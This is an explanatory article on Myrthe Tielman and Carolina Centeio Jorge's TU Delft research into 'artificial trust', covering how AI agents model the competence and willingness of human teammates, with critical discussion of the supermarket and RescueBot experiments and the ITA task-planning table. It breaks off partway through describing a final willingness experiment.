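# Myrthe Tielman on artificial trust: how AI agents should judge the trustworthiness of their human teammates

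## What artificial trust means and where the idea came from

Artificial trust is an artificial agent's belief about how trustworthy another party is, meaning how far that party can and will do a given task in a given situation. The agent may be a robot or software. Research on trust and technology has mostly looked at people who trust machines too much or too little. Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands have spent several years studying situations where the machine has to judge the person.

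Myrthe Tielman is an assistant professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at TU Delft. According to her university profile page, *Myrthe Tielman*, she has a background in cognitive artificial intelligence, wrote her doctorate on a virtual coach for the therapy of post-traumatic stress disorder, and then worked on formal ways to represent human norms and values before taking up her present post in 2019. She has contributed to the work on artificial trust as a co-author and supervisor. Carolina Centeio Jorge is the first author of most of the papers and wrote her doctoral thesis on the subject, with Catholijn Jonker and Mark Neerincx as promotors (the professors responsible for a Dutch thesis) and Tielman as copromotor. Jonker is full professor of Interactive Intelligence at Delft, and her research covers negotiation, teamwork and cognitive modelling, according to the podcast biography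 *Catholijn Jonker*.

The series began in May 2021 at a workshop on trust among software agents. The paper presented there, *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021), first defined an agent's trust in a person as a belief. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) set out the plan of Centeio Jorge's doctoral project, and *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) listed the steps between such a belief and an agent that acts on it. The series' first experiment with human participants appeared in a journal in 2024. Centeio Jorge defended the thesis on 1 April 2026. The same year, Tielman was first author of an overview of the wider field. The overview grew out of three workshops with psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists.

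### Decisions that require a judgement about a person

In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe a human-agent team as at least one human and one artificial agent who work towards a shared goal, have different roles and depend on each other to some degree. The agent in such a team regularly has to make choices that depend on what a particular person is likely to do.

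Centeio Jorge (2026) begins *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* with the SMURF (Soft Miniaturised Underground Robotic Finder), a small two-wheeled robot that EU-funded researchers developed to look for survivors in the rubble after earthquakes and other disasters. Human operators can steer it from a safe distance, but Centeio Jorge imagines an autonomous version that finds a victim and must choose which human to call for help. The best choice depends on who is strong enough to carry the victim, who would be quick, and who is motivated to go there at all. A robot with estimates of all three could choose better, with less risk to the team.

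An agent faces the same problem when it assigns work. In 2022, Centeio Jorge and colleagues gave the example of an agent that has captured an image and needs somebody to identify it. The agent has to work out which teammate would do it, how well, and whether that person would need help. If it expects someone to fail at part of a job, it can help them or ask somebody else.

An agent also has to decide when to step in. Centeio Jorge adapts an example from the ethics of automated driving, in which either a human or an artificial agent can drive a car. The human drives by default, following the agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when it detects danger. To take over at the right time, the agent needs to judge whether this human will act safely.

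An agent can judge whether to trust someone without judging their character. Tielman and colleagues give a deliberately simple example in which an agent can ask either of two people for help, one busy and far away, the other idle and close by. They write that it makes sense for the agent to distrust the first person, though few people would call that distrust in everyday English.

### Trust and trustworthiness

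The Delft papers distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which ordinary speech often confuses. Trust is an attitude of the trustor, the party who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, the party who is trusted. For example, someone can be a good driver without anyone on the team knowing it, but a teammate has to believe they drive well to trust them with the driving.

Trust is appropriate when it matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues used the example of a driver to show the risks of trusting too much or too little. Someone who trusts an unskilled driver may end up in a crash, while someone who refuses a lift from a good driver may have to walk. The 2021 paper wrote the match between trust and trustworthiness as an equivalence (≡). In the thesis, Centeio Jorge changed this to "approximately equal" (≈), which is more realistic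 because nobody can measure a person's trustworthiness directly.

Trust in this sense is also separate from the agent's resulting behaviour, which the papers call "reliance". Centeio Jorge distinguishes evaluating a person from deciding to depend on them. The same evaluation can lead to different decisions as the risk changes. In an emergency, a fairly low estimate may be enough to act on.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

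Centeio Jorge puts the idea into one line:

T(x, y, τ, ε) = B_x(TW_y,τ,ε(x))

On the left, T is trust, x is the trustor and y is the trustee. τ (tau) is the task and ε (epsilon) is the environment, which covers outside conditions such as the weather, the workload or the trustee's emotional state. On the right, B_x is a belief that x holds. TW is trustworthiness, and its subscripts specify whose it is, for which task and in which environment. The x in the last brackets means that this is y's trustworthiness towards x in particular. The equation means that x's trust in y, for task τ in environment ε, is x's belief about how trustworthy y is towards x for that task in that environment. This is called natural trust when x is a person and artificial trust when x is a robot or a program.

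The notation needs a symbol for the task because someone who is always punctual may deserve trust for any task that depends on being on time, but that trust doesn't carry over to driving safely. It also needs a symbol for the environment because a driver who can manage a lane change on a clear day may not manage it in fog.

The final x means that trustworthiness varies with the trustor, even though it is a property of the trustee. It varies because trustworthiness includes more than skill. A person's ability to drive is the same whoever sits beside them, but their goodwill and the fit between their principles and the trustor's depend on who the trustor is. In the car example, the human may follow one agent's instructions and ignore another's because they rely on the first agent's knowledge and doubt the second's. The human is then more trustworthy to the first agent. Tielman and colleagues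 conclude that trustworthiness is more than an objective property of the trustee. This is slightly inconsistent with the 2021 paper, which called it an objective property and added the dependence on the trustor a page later.

The 2021 version of the definition was T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x)), with no task or environment. Both appeared only later in that paper, where the definition was applied to one specific model of human trustworthiness. The thesis includes them in the general formula, so trust is always defined relative to a task and an environment.

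"Belief" is a technical term from the belief-desire-intention architecture, a standard design for software agents, where it means any changeable notion that an agent has about the world. It implies nothing about inner experience. Game-theoretic models instead treat trust as an expectation about the other side's moves, given the payoffs, and Bayesian models treat it as a probability distribution over possible behaviours, which the agent updates as evidence comes in. Centeio Jorge prefers an explicit belief because it can hold several components, such as competence and willingness, and because people can inspect and challenge the numbers. She also thinks the approaches could be combined, for instance by using Bayesian methods to update the belief.

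The formula defines what an agent has to estimate, but it doesn't specify how the agent should get a value for TW from what it sees a person do. Most of the thesis also leaves this open, at least in formal terms. Centeio Jorge writes that the later chapters do not take the formalisation any further.

### Where the pieces came from

Centeio Jorge traces the idea of modelling artificial trust to social-science definitions of trust between people. In computer science, the idea appears in research on multi-agent systems, where programs interact with each other without human involvement. An agent in such a system often cannot know how another will behave, and designers have used trust for security and control. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed much of the theory. In their account, trust requires a trustor, a trustee, an action that the trustor leaves to the trustee, and a goal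 of the trustor's that the action affects. In a 2004 paper they divided an agent's trust into three beliefs, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues summarised in 2023. The competence belief is that the trustee has the abilities the task requires. The willingness belief is that the trustee will do the task in the given context, whatever their abilities. The dependence belief is about how much the trustor needs the trustee for the task. Competence and willingness became the core of artificial trust in the Delft work. Falcone also sat on Centeio Jorge's doctoral committee.

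A theory built for programs does not explain what makes a human competent or willing, or how a machine could detect these qualities, so the group turned to organisational psychology. They used the ABI model of Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), in which a person's trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. They adopted the model's account of trustworthiness but not its definition of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and perceived trustworthiness is one of the things that lead to it. The Delft group defines trust as the perception of trustworthiness itself and treats the willingness to take a risk as part of the later decision. This definition is more workable for a machine, because a program can store an estimate of trustworthiness, while it is hard to say what a robot's willingness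 to be vulnerable would consist of.

In robotics, Hebert Azevedo-Sá and colleagues (2021) introduced "artificial trust" for a relationship in which the trustor is an artificial agent, and "natural trust" for one in which the trustor is human. They adapted Bing Cai Kok and Harold Soh's earlier definition of trust as a latent variable with several dimensions that links past events to the trustor's later choice to rely on the trustee. A latent variable can't be observed directly, so the agent has to calculate it from other things. In their 2021 workshop paper, the Delft researchers still wrote simply of an agent's trust in a human. They had adopted the new term by 2022, but the robotics model centred on capabilities, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues expected that an agent would have to consider more dimensions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Azevedo-Sá and colleagues meant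 "capability" broadly enough to include traits such as honesty. Lionel Robert, who had helped introduce the term, later joined the Delft researchers in writing *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024).

"Computational trust" covers any attempt to turn trust into an algorithm, including programs that simulate or estimate a human's trust in a machine, which is natural trust. Centeio Jorge and Tielman use "artificial trust" only when the machine itself is the trustor.

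### Is "trust" the right word?

Both the thesis and the overview report that some researchers object to using the word "trust" for artificial agents. These researchers hold that trust is a purely human phenomenon which nobody can truly model, and that developers should instead speak of "expectation" or "reliability", terms already accepted in research on humans and agents. This view is intuitive because trust between people involves feeling and moral expectation, so someone let down by a trusted friend feels betrayed. When a rescue robot's chosen helper never arrives, the robot has made a bad prediction. If nothing more than that can go wrong for the robot, the word "prediction" might seem sufficient.

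In their reply from Delft, Tielman and colleagues concede most of this. They write that artificial trust refers to mechanisms that are inspired by human trust but need not be the same as it. They mean an internal model of someone's trustworthiness that an agent uses to decide, under uncertainty, whether to rely on that person. The model could be as simple as a single variable that goes up and down with new information. Centeio Jorge adds that a separate term lets researchers build models for machines that do not have to agree with social science theories.

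Once the claim is that modest, little philosophical disagreement remains, and the choice of word becomes a practical one. "Reliability" suggests a track record that is the same for every observer. The estimate defined above can differ with the task, the circumstances and who is asking, and it separates what people can do from what they are willing to do. "Expectation" is broad enough to cover all that, but it applies just as well to things that have no abilities or intentions, such as the weather. "Trust" already implies this structure, but it also invites talk of "distrust", and saying that a machine distrusts a colleague sounds as if it had passed a moral judgement, when it may only have registered that the colleague is busy.

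Centeio Jorge mentions another source of resistance: people fear that being labelled "untrustworthy" could lose them a job or a loan. She suggests that the separate term may ease such worries. It probably wouldn't help much with this one, because a person turned down over a low score loses the opportunity whatever the score is called.

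## How an agent could judge a person from behaviour

An agent must infer whether a teammate is competent and willing from what the person does, such as how long they take over a task and whether they finish it. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) proposed a conceptual model for forming a belief about the person from such observations.

Earlier models mostly relied on one measure. Samuele Vinanzi and colleagues (2019) based a robot's judgement on its memory of how often a person had been reliable. Vidullan Surendran and Alan Wagner (2019) used social cues from video of people interacting with a robot. The robotics model of Azevedo-Sá and colleagues compared a person's capabilities with the task's requirements. The Delft researchers objected that all these models treated trustworthiness as a single quantity, and mainly as a matter of performance.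 A single score doesn't show why someone has a poor record. A person who tries and fails may need help, while one who could succeed but keeps declining may need a different task.

### From behaviour to hidden characteristics

The model depends on a distinction between krypta and manifesta, which Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta drew in 2001 and Falcone and colleagues later applied to software agents. Krypta are a person's hidden characteristics that bear on trustworthiness, and manifesta are the observable behaviours that give clues to those characteristics. The agent uses the manifesta to estimate the krypta, then forms its beliefs about the person's competence and willingness from those estimates. Outside factors, such as an interruption or a lack of opportunity, can also affect both beliefs.

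The researchers used the three qualities of the ABI model as the krypta. They did not know whether these suited human-agent teams, but they found nothing closer in the literature.

Ability is the set of skills and competencies that gives someone influence in a particular domain. An agent can look for it in how quickly a person completes tasks or how well they score, how much effort they put in, and how well they use their tools.

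Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor for reasons other than selfish profit. It is specific to a relationship and can take time to develop, so it will be hard for an agent to detect in a first meeting. The researchers suggested that in a team with several agents, one sign of benevolence would be a person helping a particular agent more than the others.

Integrity means the trustee holds to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Its signs include keeping commitments, telling the truth and treating teammates fairly. Integrity is not clearly separate from benevolence, since some researchers count commitment and availability under benevolence instead.

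In the 2022 model, the belief about competence depends on ability, while the belief about willingness depends on benevolence and integrity. In an experiment published two years later, the same researchers also linked ability to willingness. This is plausible, since people may be more willing to take on work they find easy.

The model also has a block called "strategy", made up of the cost and benefit that a person perceives in a task. The researchers added it after they noticed in early trials that participants seemed to settle on whatever options looked advantageous and then stick to them. They cite the law of least effort, according to which people choose the easier of two equally rewarding tasks. What counts as effort differs between people. Someone with a photographic memory, for instance, may find it effortless to fetch an unfamiliar product. The researchers left open how an agent could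 observe perceived cost and benefit, but speculated that the agent might infer them from repeated behaviour.

### Combining the estimates

An agent that has estimated someone's ability, benevolence and integrity still has to combine the three. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, proposed a weighted sum. In the notation of the general definition, it is:

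B_x(TW_y,τ,ε(x)) = W_τ,ε · [B_x(Ab_y,τ,ε), B_x(Ben_y,τ,ε(x)), B_x(I_y,τ,ε(x))]

Ab, Ben and I stand for ability, benevolence and integrity, and W is a list of three weights. The dot means the agent multiplies each belief by its weight and adds up the results. Only ability has no (x), because it does not vary with the trustor.

The weights depend on the task and the setting. Suppose an agent rates someone 0.9 for ability, 0.4 for benevolence and 0.5 for integrity. On an assembly line, where ability may be almost all that matters, the weights could be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.81. A search and rescue mission may require moral decisions, so integrity could carry more weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the same person scores 0.65. These numbers are invented, because the researchers proposed no values.

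They did offer a taxonomy of the circumstances that might change the weights, based partly on a classification of human-robot teams by Parashar and colleagues (2019). It lists nine characteristics of the task: its nature (physical or cognitive), output, workload, criticality, time frame, stimuli, planning, interdependence and consequences. Seven more describe the team: its lifespan, composition, shared knowledge, spatial distribution, role hierarchy, expertise hierarchy and communication. Some of these affect which qualities matter. For example, people may expect more integrity from a coordinator than from someone with a narrow task. Others affect which clues the agent can get, since a remote teammate gives off fewer social signals than one in the same room.

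Colleagues on an assembly line may see each other every day for months, but rescuers may meet for the first time in the field. The chapter suggests that such short-lived teams need "swift trust", which people form at once from surface cues and outside information and then adjust as they work together. In the rescue example, the mission may make integrity more important but leave the agent too little time to judge it.

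Centeio Jorge acknowledges in the thesis that the group never tested how the weights should vary, and that different combinations of beliefs can produce the same total. A highly competent but reluctant person could score the same as a keen but unskilled one, so the problem with single scores returns unless the agent also keeps the separate beliefs. A sum also lets strength in one quality make up for a complete lack of another, but someone certain to refuse a task won't complete it, however skilled they are. According to the 2024 chapter, more complex structures may be needed.

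### The supermarket experiment

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, tested possible manifesta on 54 people, recruited mostly through their own networks. Of the participants, 42 were aged 25 to 34, and 43 described their cultural background as European. Each took part from home through a web browser while on a call with the experimenter.

Each participant spent ten minutes in a supermarket in a grid world, a simple two-dimensional computer environment, collecting products for online orders that two artificial agents, X and Z, were processing. Each agent displayed a product it needed. The participant chose one to help by pressing "Help X" or "Help Z", and the other agent treated this as a rejection and displayed a new product. The participant then searched the aisles and either brought the product back and pressed "Collected" or pressed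 "Give up". The "Collected" button worked even without the right product, so participants could lie. The agents followed a script and learned nothing, but participants did not know this. The researchers calculated all the measures from the logs.

The game kept a personal score and a team score. A success added 10 points to both, and giving up took 5 from both. A lie added 10 points to the personal score but took 5 from the team score, so someone who cared only about their own score had good reason to lie.

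The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, mainly to produce a wider range of behaviour. The control group played the basic game, in which people could see products only from nearby. The ability group could see every product from anywhere. The benevolence group had to imagine that X was a friend and Z a newcomer, and X spoke in a friendlier way and had an avatar the same colour as the participant's. The integrity group imagined they had a temporary job that paid according to their personal score.

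After the game, participants rated their own ability, their benevolence towards each agent and their integrity on a seven-point scale. The researchers had adapted the questions from a questionnaire about trust in military teams.

### What the agents could have measured

The researchers measured ability by speed and by the time and number of moves per successful task, adjusted for the distance to the products. The table below gives the other measures, along with two measures of success, which they treated as consequences of trustworthiness. The right-hand column applies them to an invented participant. This person accepts 12 of the 20 tasks that agent X presents, completes 11 and lies about one. The person also accepts and completes 8 tasks for agent Z.

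| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Successes for X ÷ successes for both agents | 11/19 ≈ 0.58 |
| Honesty | Lies to both agents ÷ accepted tasks for both | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Commitment | Give-ups for both agents ÷ accepted tasks for both | 0/20 = 0 |
| Fairness 1 | Absolute difference between the lie rates for X and Z | 1/12 − 0/8 ≈ 0.08 |
| Fairness 2 | Absolute difference between the give-up rates for X and Z | 0/12 − 0/8 = 0 |
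| Absolute success | Successes for X | 11 |
| Relative success | Successes for X ÷ tasks X presented | 11/20 = 0.55 |

This person would finish with 200 personal points and 185 team points.

The paper defines "honesty" as a lie rate, so a perfectly honest person scores 0. Its results tables appear to reverse the scale, because they show 1 for a group in which nobody seems to have lied. On that scale, the person in the example would score 0.95. The tables seem to reverse the scales for commitment and fairness too.

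### The results

The attempts to vary people's behaviour had mixed success. The benevolence group rated its own benevolence towards X at 4.6 on average and the control group at 3.6, with a probability of about 90% that the difference was real. But favouritism was around 0.6 in both groups, so the story may have made people feel more warmly towards X without making them help it much more. The ability group averaged about 51 seconds per successful task and the control group 71, but the estimates were so uncertain that the probability of a real difference was only about 82%. The integrity manipulation failed because almost nobody in any group lied or gave up.

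The researchers then pooled the groups and looked at correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. People's overall rating of their own trustworthiness correlated 0.5 with relative success and 0.3 with absolute success. Self-rated benevolence correlated 0.3 with favouritism. Self-rated ability correlated 0.2 with speed and −0.2 with time per task, and self-rated integrity correlated 0.1 with honesty.

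These figures suggest that participants' logged behaviour reflected something they also recognised in themselves. However, they rated themselves after playing, and those who had just spent ten minutes mostly helping X may have called themselves benevolent towards X for that reason. The ratings are therefore not a fully independent check on the behaviour.

The highest correlation, 0.8, was between favouritism and relative success, and it follows largely from how the researchers defined the two measures. Both divide the person's number of successes for X, favouritism by all the person's successes and relative success by the number of tasks X presented. X presented a new task each time the person chose Z, so the number of tasks X presented is roughly the number the person accepted from both agents. If people complete nearly everything they accept, the two denominators are almost the same. In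 the example they are 19 and 20, and they differ because of the single lie. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that the definitions led them to expect a high correlation. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that benevolence makes people more trustworthy.

The same applies to the correlation of −0.7 between time per task and absolute success, because people who work faster usually complete more tasks in ten minutes.

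Relative success is also odd as a measure of trustworthiness, because someone who completed every task and divided their help equally between the two agents would score only about 0.5 with each. Each time they helped one agent, it counted as rejecting the other.

### Goals and the move away from ABI

Finally, the researchers asked participants what their goals had been, allowing several answers. They added this question after a pilot with four people, so 50 answered it. Of these, 39 had tried to collect as many products as possible and 34 to collect them as fast as possible. About half said they chose the easiest products, judging by the icon (26) or by the distance (25). Twenty-six wanted to maximise the team score and 16 their personal score. Fifteen wanted to help both agents equally, and only two specifically wanted to help X.

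Participants seemed to treat the game as a puzzle to solve efficiently. They rarely looked at the chat and tended to forget the background story. Some said they did not see the agents as teammates, or that questions about their own benevolence towards the agents made no sense. An agent trying to predict such a person's next task could find the distance to the product more useful than an estimate of the person's goodwill.

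The researchers concluded that ability, benevolence and integrity affect trustworthiness but may not be the best krypta for human-agent teams. Centeio Jorge explains in the thesis that these findings discouraged the group from basing an agent's decisions on those three qualities. They returned to Falcone and Castelfranchi's more general beliefs about competence and willingness. Ability could still inform the belief about competence, but willingness seemed to depend more on how a person weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a particular task. Benevolence and integrity probably still influence that weighing, Centeio Jorge adds.

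The change of direction is reasonable, but the experiment gives only limited grounds for dismissing integrity. Lying was the easiest way to raise a personal score, since a participant could accept a task and press "Collected" without going anywhere. A person who weighed only effort against personal points would have lied constantly, but almost nobody did. Participants may have been honest, cared about the team score or simply wanted to play the game properly. The researchers also suspect that some felt watched because the experimenter was on the call. The study could not separate these explanations, and a quality that hardly varies between participants cannot predict differences in their behaviour.

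The task may have favoured strategy over benevolence. It was short, the agents needed little real cooperation, and it mattered little which one a person helped. It also gave no way to fail through lack of skill, because every unsuccessful task counted as a lie or a give-up. Server delays, which were worse for people further away, may also have distorted the results.

### Nothing to check the estimate against

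Even with a better-designed task, the researchers would lack what they call a "ground truth", meaning an independent measure of a person's trustworthiness to compare with the agent's estimate. An agent can check whether somebody completed a task, but the result doesn't show how benevolent or honest that person is, because someone may fail for lack of skill, lack of interest or bad luck.

The supermarket study used self-ratings and task success as substitutes for a direct measure of trustworthiness. Self-ratings are unreliable because people may misjudge themselves, especially when they do not know how others performed. Task success is more objective, but in this study it overlapped with the measures it was meant to check. Centeio Jorge warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which researchers define trustworthiness, choose measures that fit the definition and then design a study that confirms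 their assumptions.

As a partial solution, the thesis proposes comparing models with simple baselines, such as an agent that gives every person or every task the same trust value. If a team performs better when its agent uses the more detailed model, that model is useful for the team's work, even if nobody can say whether a benevolence score of 0.4 is correct. Researchers would have to decide what counts as better performance, since a model that speeds up the work might leave people less satisfied with it. The supermarket study could not make this comparison because its agents were scripted and formed no beliefs about the participants.

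## Experiments in simulated search and rescue

Unlike the scripted agents in the supermarket, RescueBot, a virtual robot, can form beliefs about its human partner during a mission and act on them. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) examines how people react when a robot tells them how much it trusts them. In the experiment, 120 people each played one mission with RescueBot in a grid world. An agent that makes decisions about people should be able to explain those decisions, but the explanation may be unwelcome. The researchers give the example of a pilot flying in fog who is sure they can handle the conditions. Their artificial co-pilot correctly believes that they can't, and calls for help.

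The human and the robot have ten minutes to find six victims on a map with ten areas and bring them to a rescue zone. Either teammate can rescue a mildly injured victim alone, though two are faster, and rescuing a critically injured victim takes both. Rocks, trees and stones block some of the areas. Removing rocks takes both teammates, only the robot can remove trees, and either can clear stones. The human sees only what is close by and talks to the robot by pressing buttons that send preset messages, such as one saying they will search a certain area. The robot therefore has to decide whether to believe what its partner reports.

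### How RescueBot scored its partner

RescueBot kept separate scores for three tasks: searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. For each task it held a competence belief and a willingness belief, both starting at 0. After each relevant act, it raised or lowered the beliefs by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the task was and how much the teammates needed each other for it. The trust score was the sum of the two:

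Trust = competence + willingness, kept between −1 and 1

Suppose a participant reports a critically injured victim in a place where there is none. RescueBot treats this as a lie and lowers both of its beliefs about rescuing victims by 0.4. Leaving aside a further adjustment for preferences, each belief falls from 0 to −0.4, and trust, which is their sum, falls to −0.8. The same lie about a mildly injured victim lowers each belief by 0.2, so trust falls to −0.4. After two lies about critically injured victims, the sum would be −1.6, but the trust score cannot go below −1.

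The rule lowers the robot's beliefs about the participant's competence and willingness equally, but the robot can't tell whether the participant lied or pressed the wrong button. Even a deliberate lie shows little about whether someone can rescue a victim. Treating the two beliefs the same way loses some of the distinction between "can't" and "won't" that they were meant to capture.

The adjustment for preferences applies only to willingness. Its purpose is to avoid judging someone who turns down an unpleasant task as harshly as someone who turns down an easy one. Loghin (2024), in *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams*, a bachelor's thesis from the project, explains how the robot estimated a task's appeal. Part of the map was flooded, which slowed movement, and two elderly victims took longer to rescue. For a rescue, the robot calculated:

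Appeal = (dry ground + 2 × distance + ordinary victim) ÷ 4

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. The first factor is 1 if the task ends on dry ground, 0.5 if it keeps the person in the water and 0 if it takes them into the water. The last is 0 for the two elderly victims and 1 for the others. With a distance factor of 0.5, rescuing an ordinary victim on dry ground scores 0.75, while wading in to fetch an elderly victim scores 0.25. RescueBot lowers its belief in the person's willingness more when they refuse the higher-scoring task, and raises it more when they help with the lower-scoring one. The formula assumes that a typical user prefers less effort. RescueBot did not ask participants for their preferences or learn them from their choices.

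The robot also had a confidence value between 0 and 1, which rose when its observations of a person were consistent. Centeio Jorge and colleagues write that the robot compared its trust in the person with a threshold for the task, and its confidence with a second threshold. The students' theses give a somewhat different account. Dumitrescu (2024), whose thesis tested live charts of the robot's trust, writes that competence and willingness each had to reach their own threshold, and that the robot trusted people by default when it was not confident. Loghin adds that the robot drew a random number between 0 and 1 and used its beliefs only if the number was below its confidence, so at a confidence of 0.3 it would ignore its beliefs about 70% of the time.

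The students' version has two advantages. Great skill cannot make up for a refusal to help, whereas it could in the weighted sum the Delft group proposed in 2024. A single bad act also has less effect, because the robot updates its confidence only after it has two assessments to compare.

When RescueBot's trust was low, it could rescue mildly injured victims or clear trees and stones without waiting for its partner. However low the score, it still needed the partner for the hardest parts of the mission, which were removing rocks and rescuing critically injured victims.

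### Telling people their score

The robot used the same trust model in all six conditions, and only the way it communicated varied. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random and told them all beforehand that the robot would judge their competence and willingness. After the mission, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows the robot's final belief about the participants' competence.

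| Condition | What participants saw | Trust in robot | Satisfaction | Robot's competence belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary messages about the robot's actions | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Live text | A chat message with a reason whenever trust changed | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live bar chart | Coloured bars and an emoticon, without reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.80 |
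| Live charts with reasons | Bars, a line showing trust over time, and reasons on hovering | 4.24 | 4.31 | No significant difference |
| Text summaries | Written reports during and after the mission, with reasons | 4.09 | 4.51 | No significant difference |
| Visual summaries | Occasional charts, with reasons on hovering | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four methods that gave reasons raised both trust and satisfaction compared with the baseline. The bar chart alone produced no significant gain in either. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that a robot has to explain its trust in people, not just display it.

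The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The five methods did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that the bar chart was worse than the explanations. It also cannot show whether text works better than charts, or live messages better than summaries, because a different bachelor's student built each method, and the methods differed in design and content as well as in timing and format.

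The gain in satisfaction is partly due to the questionnaire. All seven statements were about the robot's explanations, such as whether they had enough detail. The baseline robot reported what it was doing but never explained its trust, so it was bound to score poorly on some statements.

The participants' computers may also have affected the ratings. The simulation ran more slowly on Windows laptops, which 44 of the 120 participants used. In Dumitrescu's own comparison of live charts with the baseline, everyone who saw the charts played on a MacBook, while some of the baseline group used Windows. Dumitrescu warns that the slower game may have lowered the baseline group's trust and satisfaction. In the joint paper, the researchers discarded a measure of how often people acted, partly because it varied with the operating system, but they kept the ratings.

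The students recruited participants from their personal networks. Of the 120 participants, 96 were aged 18 to 24 and 89 had a background related to computer science. People like these may find a robot's explanation of its reasoning more interesting, or easier to follow, than a firefighter would.

Most importantly, RescueBot rarely had distrust to report. Its trust scores were high in every condition, probably because the mission encouraged cooperation, so most of what participants heard about themselves was favourable. The study therefore provides little evidence about the case of the pilot in the fog. The researchers mention that hiding a poor assessment might keep relations smoother, but they consider this ethically problematic.

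### What the higher competence scores mean

In three conditions, RescueBot's final estimate of its partner's competence was higher than in the baseline. That estimate comes from the scoring rule above, and, as in the supermarket, the researchers had no independent measure of competence to compare it with. The difference therefore doesn't establish that feedback made people better rescuers.

The feedback also showed people how to earn a higher score. In the live text condition, participants who announced a search were thanked and told that the robot's trust had increased, while those who reported a victim without first announcing a search were told that it had decreased. Participants could raise their scores by learning which buttons to press, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that some may have used the feedback to guide their behaviour. One participant told Loghin that seeing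 a low score made them "want to perform better", and another liked being able to spot mistakes marked in red and correct them.

Better communication could still help a team, since announcing searches stops two teammates from searching the same room. But most of the other measures the researchers logged showed no significant difference. Loghin's separate comparison of 56 people did find a significant difference in how much of the mission people completed. Everyone who received text summaries completed all of it, while the baseline group completed 91% on average. However, ten of the 28 people in the baseline group played on the slower Windows laptops, and nobody in the other group did.

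### A table for planning who does what

RescueBot judged its partner during the mission, but a team designer has to divide up the work beforehand. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) addresses this by extending a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014. In Johnson's method, the designer lists the capacities each task requires, who has them, and whether a teammate's help is necessary, useful or impossible. With ITA, the designer also considers whether each party is willing to do the task and whether external factors, such as safety rules, allow it.

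The user first breaks the work into small tasks. For each task, they consider three performers: the human alone, the machine alone, or both together. They answer yes or no to three questions about each performer: can they do it, will they do it, and do circumstances permit it? A single "no" rules the option out. The researchers illustrate this with a human and a robot making fries. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife. The human doesn't know how to fry, is afraid of getting burnt and refuses to peel potatoes alone.

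| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peeling | No, unwilling | Yes | Yes |
| Chopping | Yes | No, not permitted | No, not permitted |
| Frying | No, unable and unwilling | Yes | No, human unable and unwilling |

An analysis of ability alone would let the human peel the potatoes and the robot chop them. The peeling row also shows that willingness can depend on a person's role, because the human won't peel alone but will peel with help. The user makes the final choice among the remaining options.

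Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated the method in two stages. They first interviewed four researchers in human-machine interaction, two at a time. The interviewees found an early version overwhelming. It had 24 cells to fill in for each task, which Centeio Jorge's team cut to nine. The team then held an online focus group with two firefighters and three researchers. The firefighters' department already had a robot that a colleague steered with a tablet. The group had twenty minutes to plan how an autonomous version could look for people in a burning building that humans could not enter.

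The participants completed the table and agreed on the result. Four of the five said it would help with planning, and one especially liked the column for external factors, because new laws may forbid a machine from doing things it can do. But the participants spent much of the session working out what the categories meant. For instance, if a firefighter steers the robot by remote control, it is unclear whether the human is doing the task alone, supporting the robot or sharing the work. Some wanted answers between yes and no, and some wanted criteria for choosing among the feasible options. One said they would not use the table when conditions were changing fast, which is a serious drawback in a fire.

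In this evaluation, a few experts found the table useful as an aid to discussion. Nobody carried out the plans, so the evaluation doesn't show whether planning with the table improves a team's performance.

### Assigning work by willingness

The final experiment in Centeio Jorge's thesis tested one part of this approach with people, namely whether a robot should consider what its partner wants to do. It was joint work with Tielman, Jonker, Lionel Robert and Ewart de Visser. In 2024, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had planned to run it on a map like RescueBot's, but they built a simpler one where all the tasks needed about the same skill, so that differences in ability would not obscure the effect of willingness.

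The 72 participants carried victims to a safe zone from four areas, two on dry ground and two in water. Each area had a near and a far part. In the water, the participant's avatar slowed down and a safety sensor beeped. The researchers also asked participants to imagine that they disliked the water and told them to spend as little time there as possible. After a practice round, participants rated their willingness to work in different conditions on a six-point scale, giving dry ground an average of 5.78 and water 3.75.

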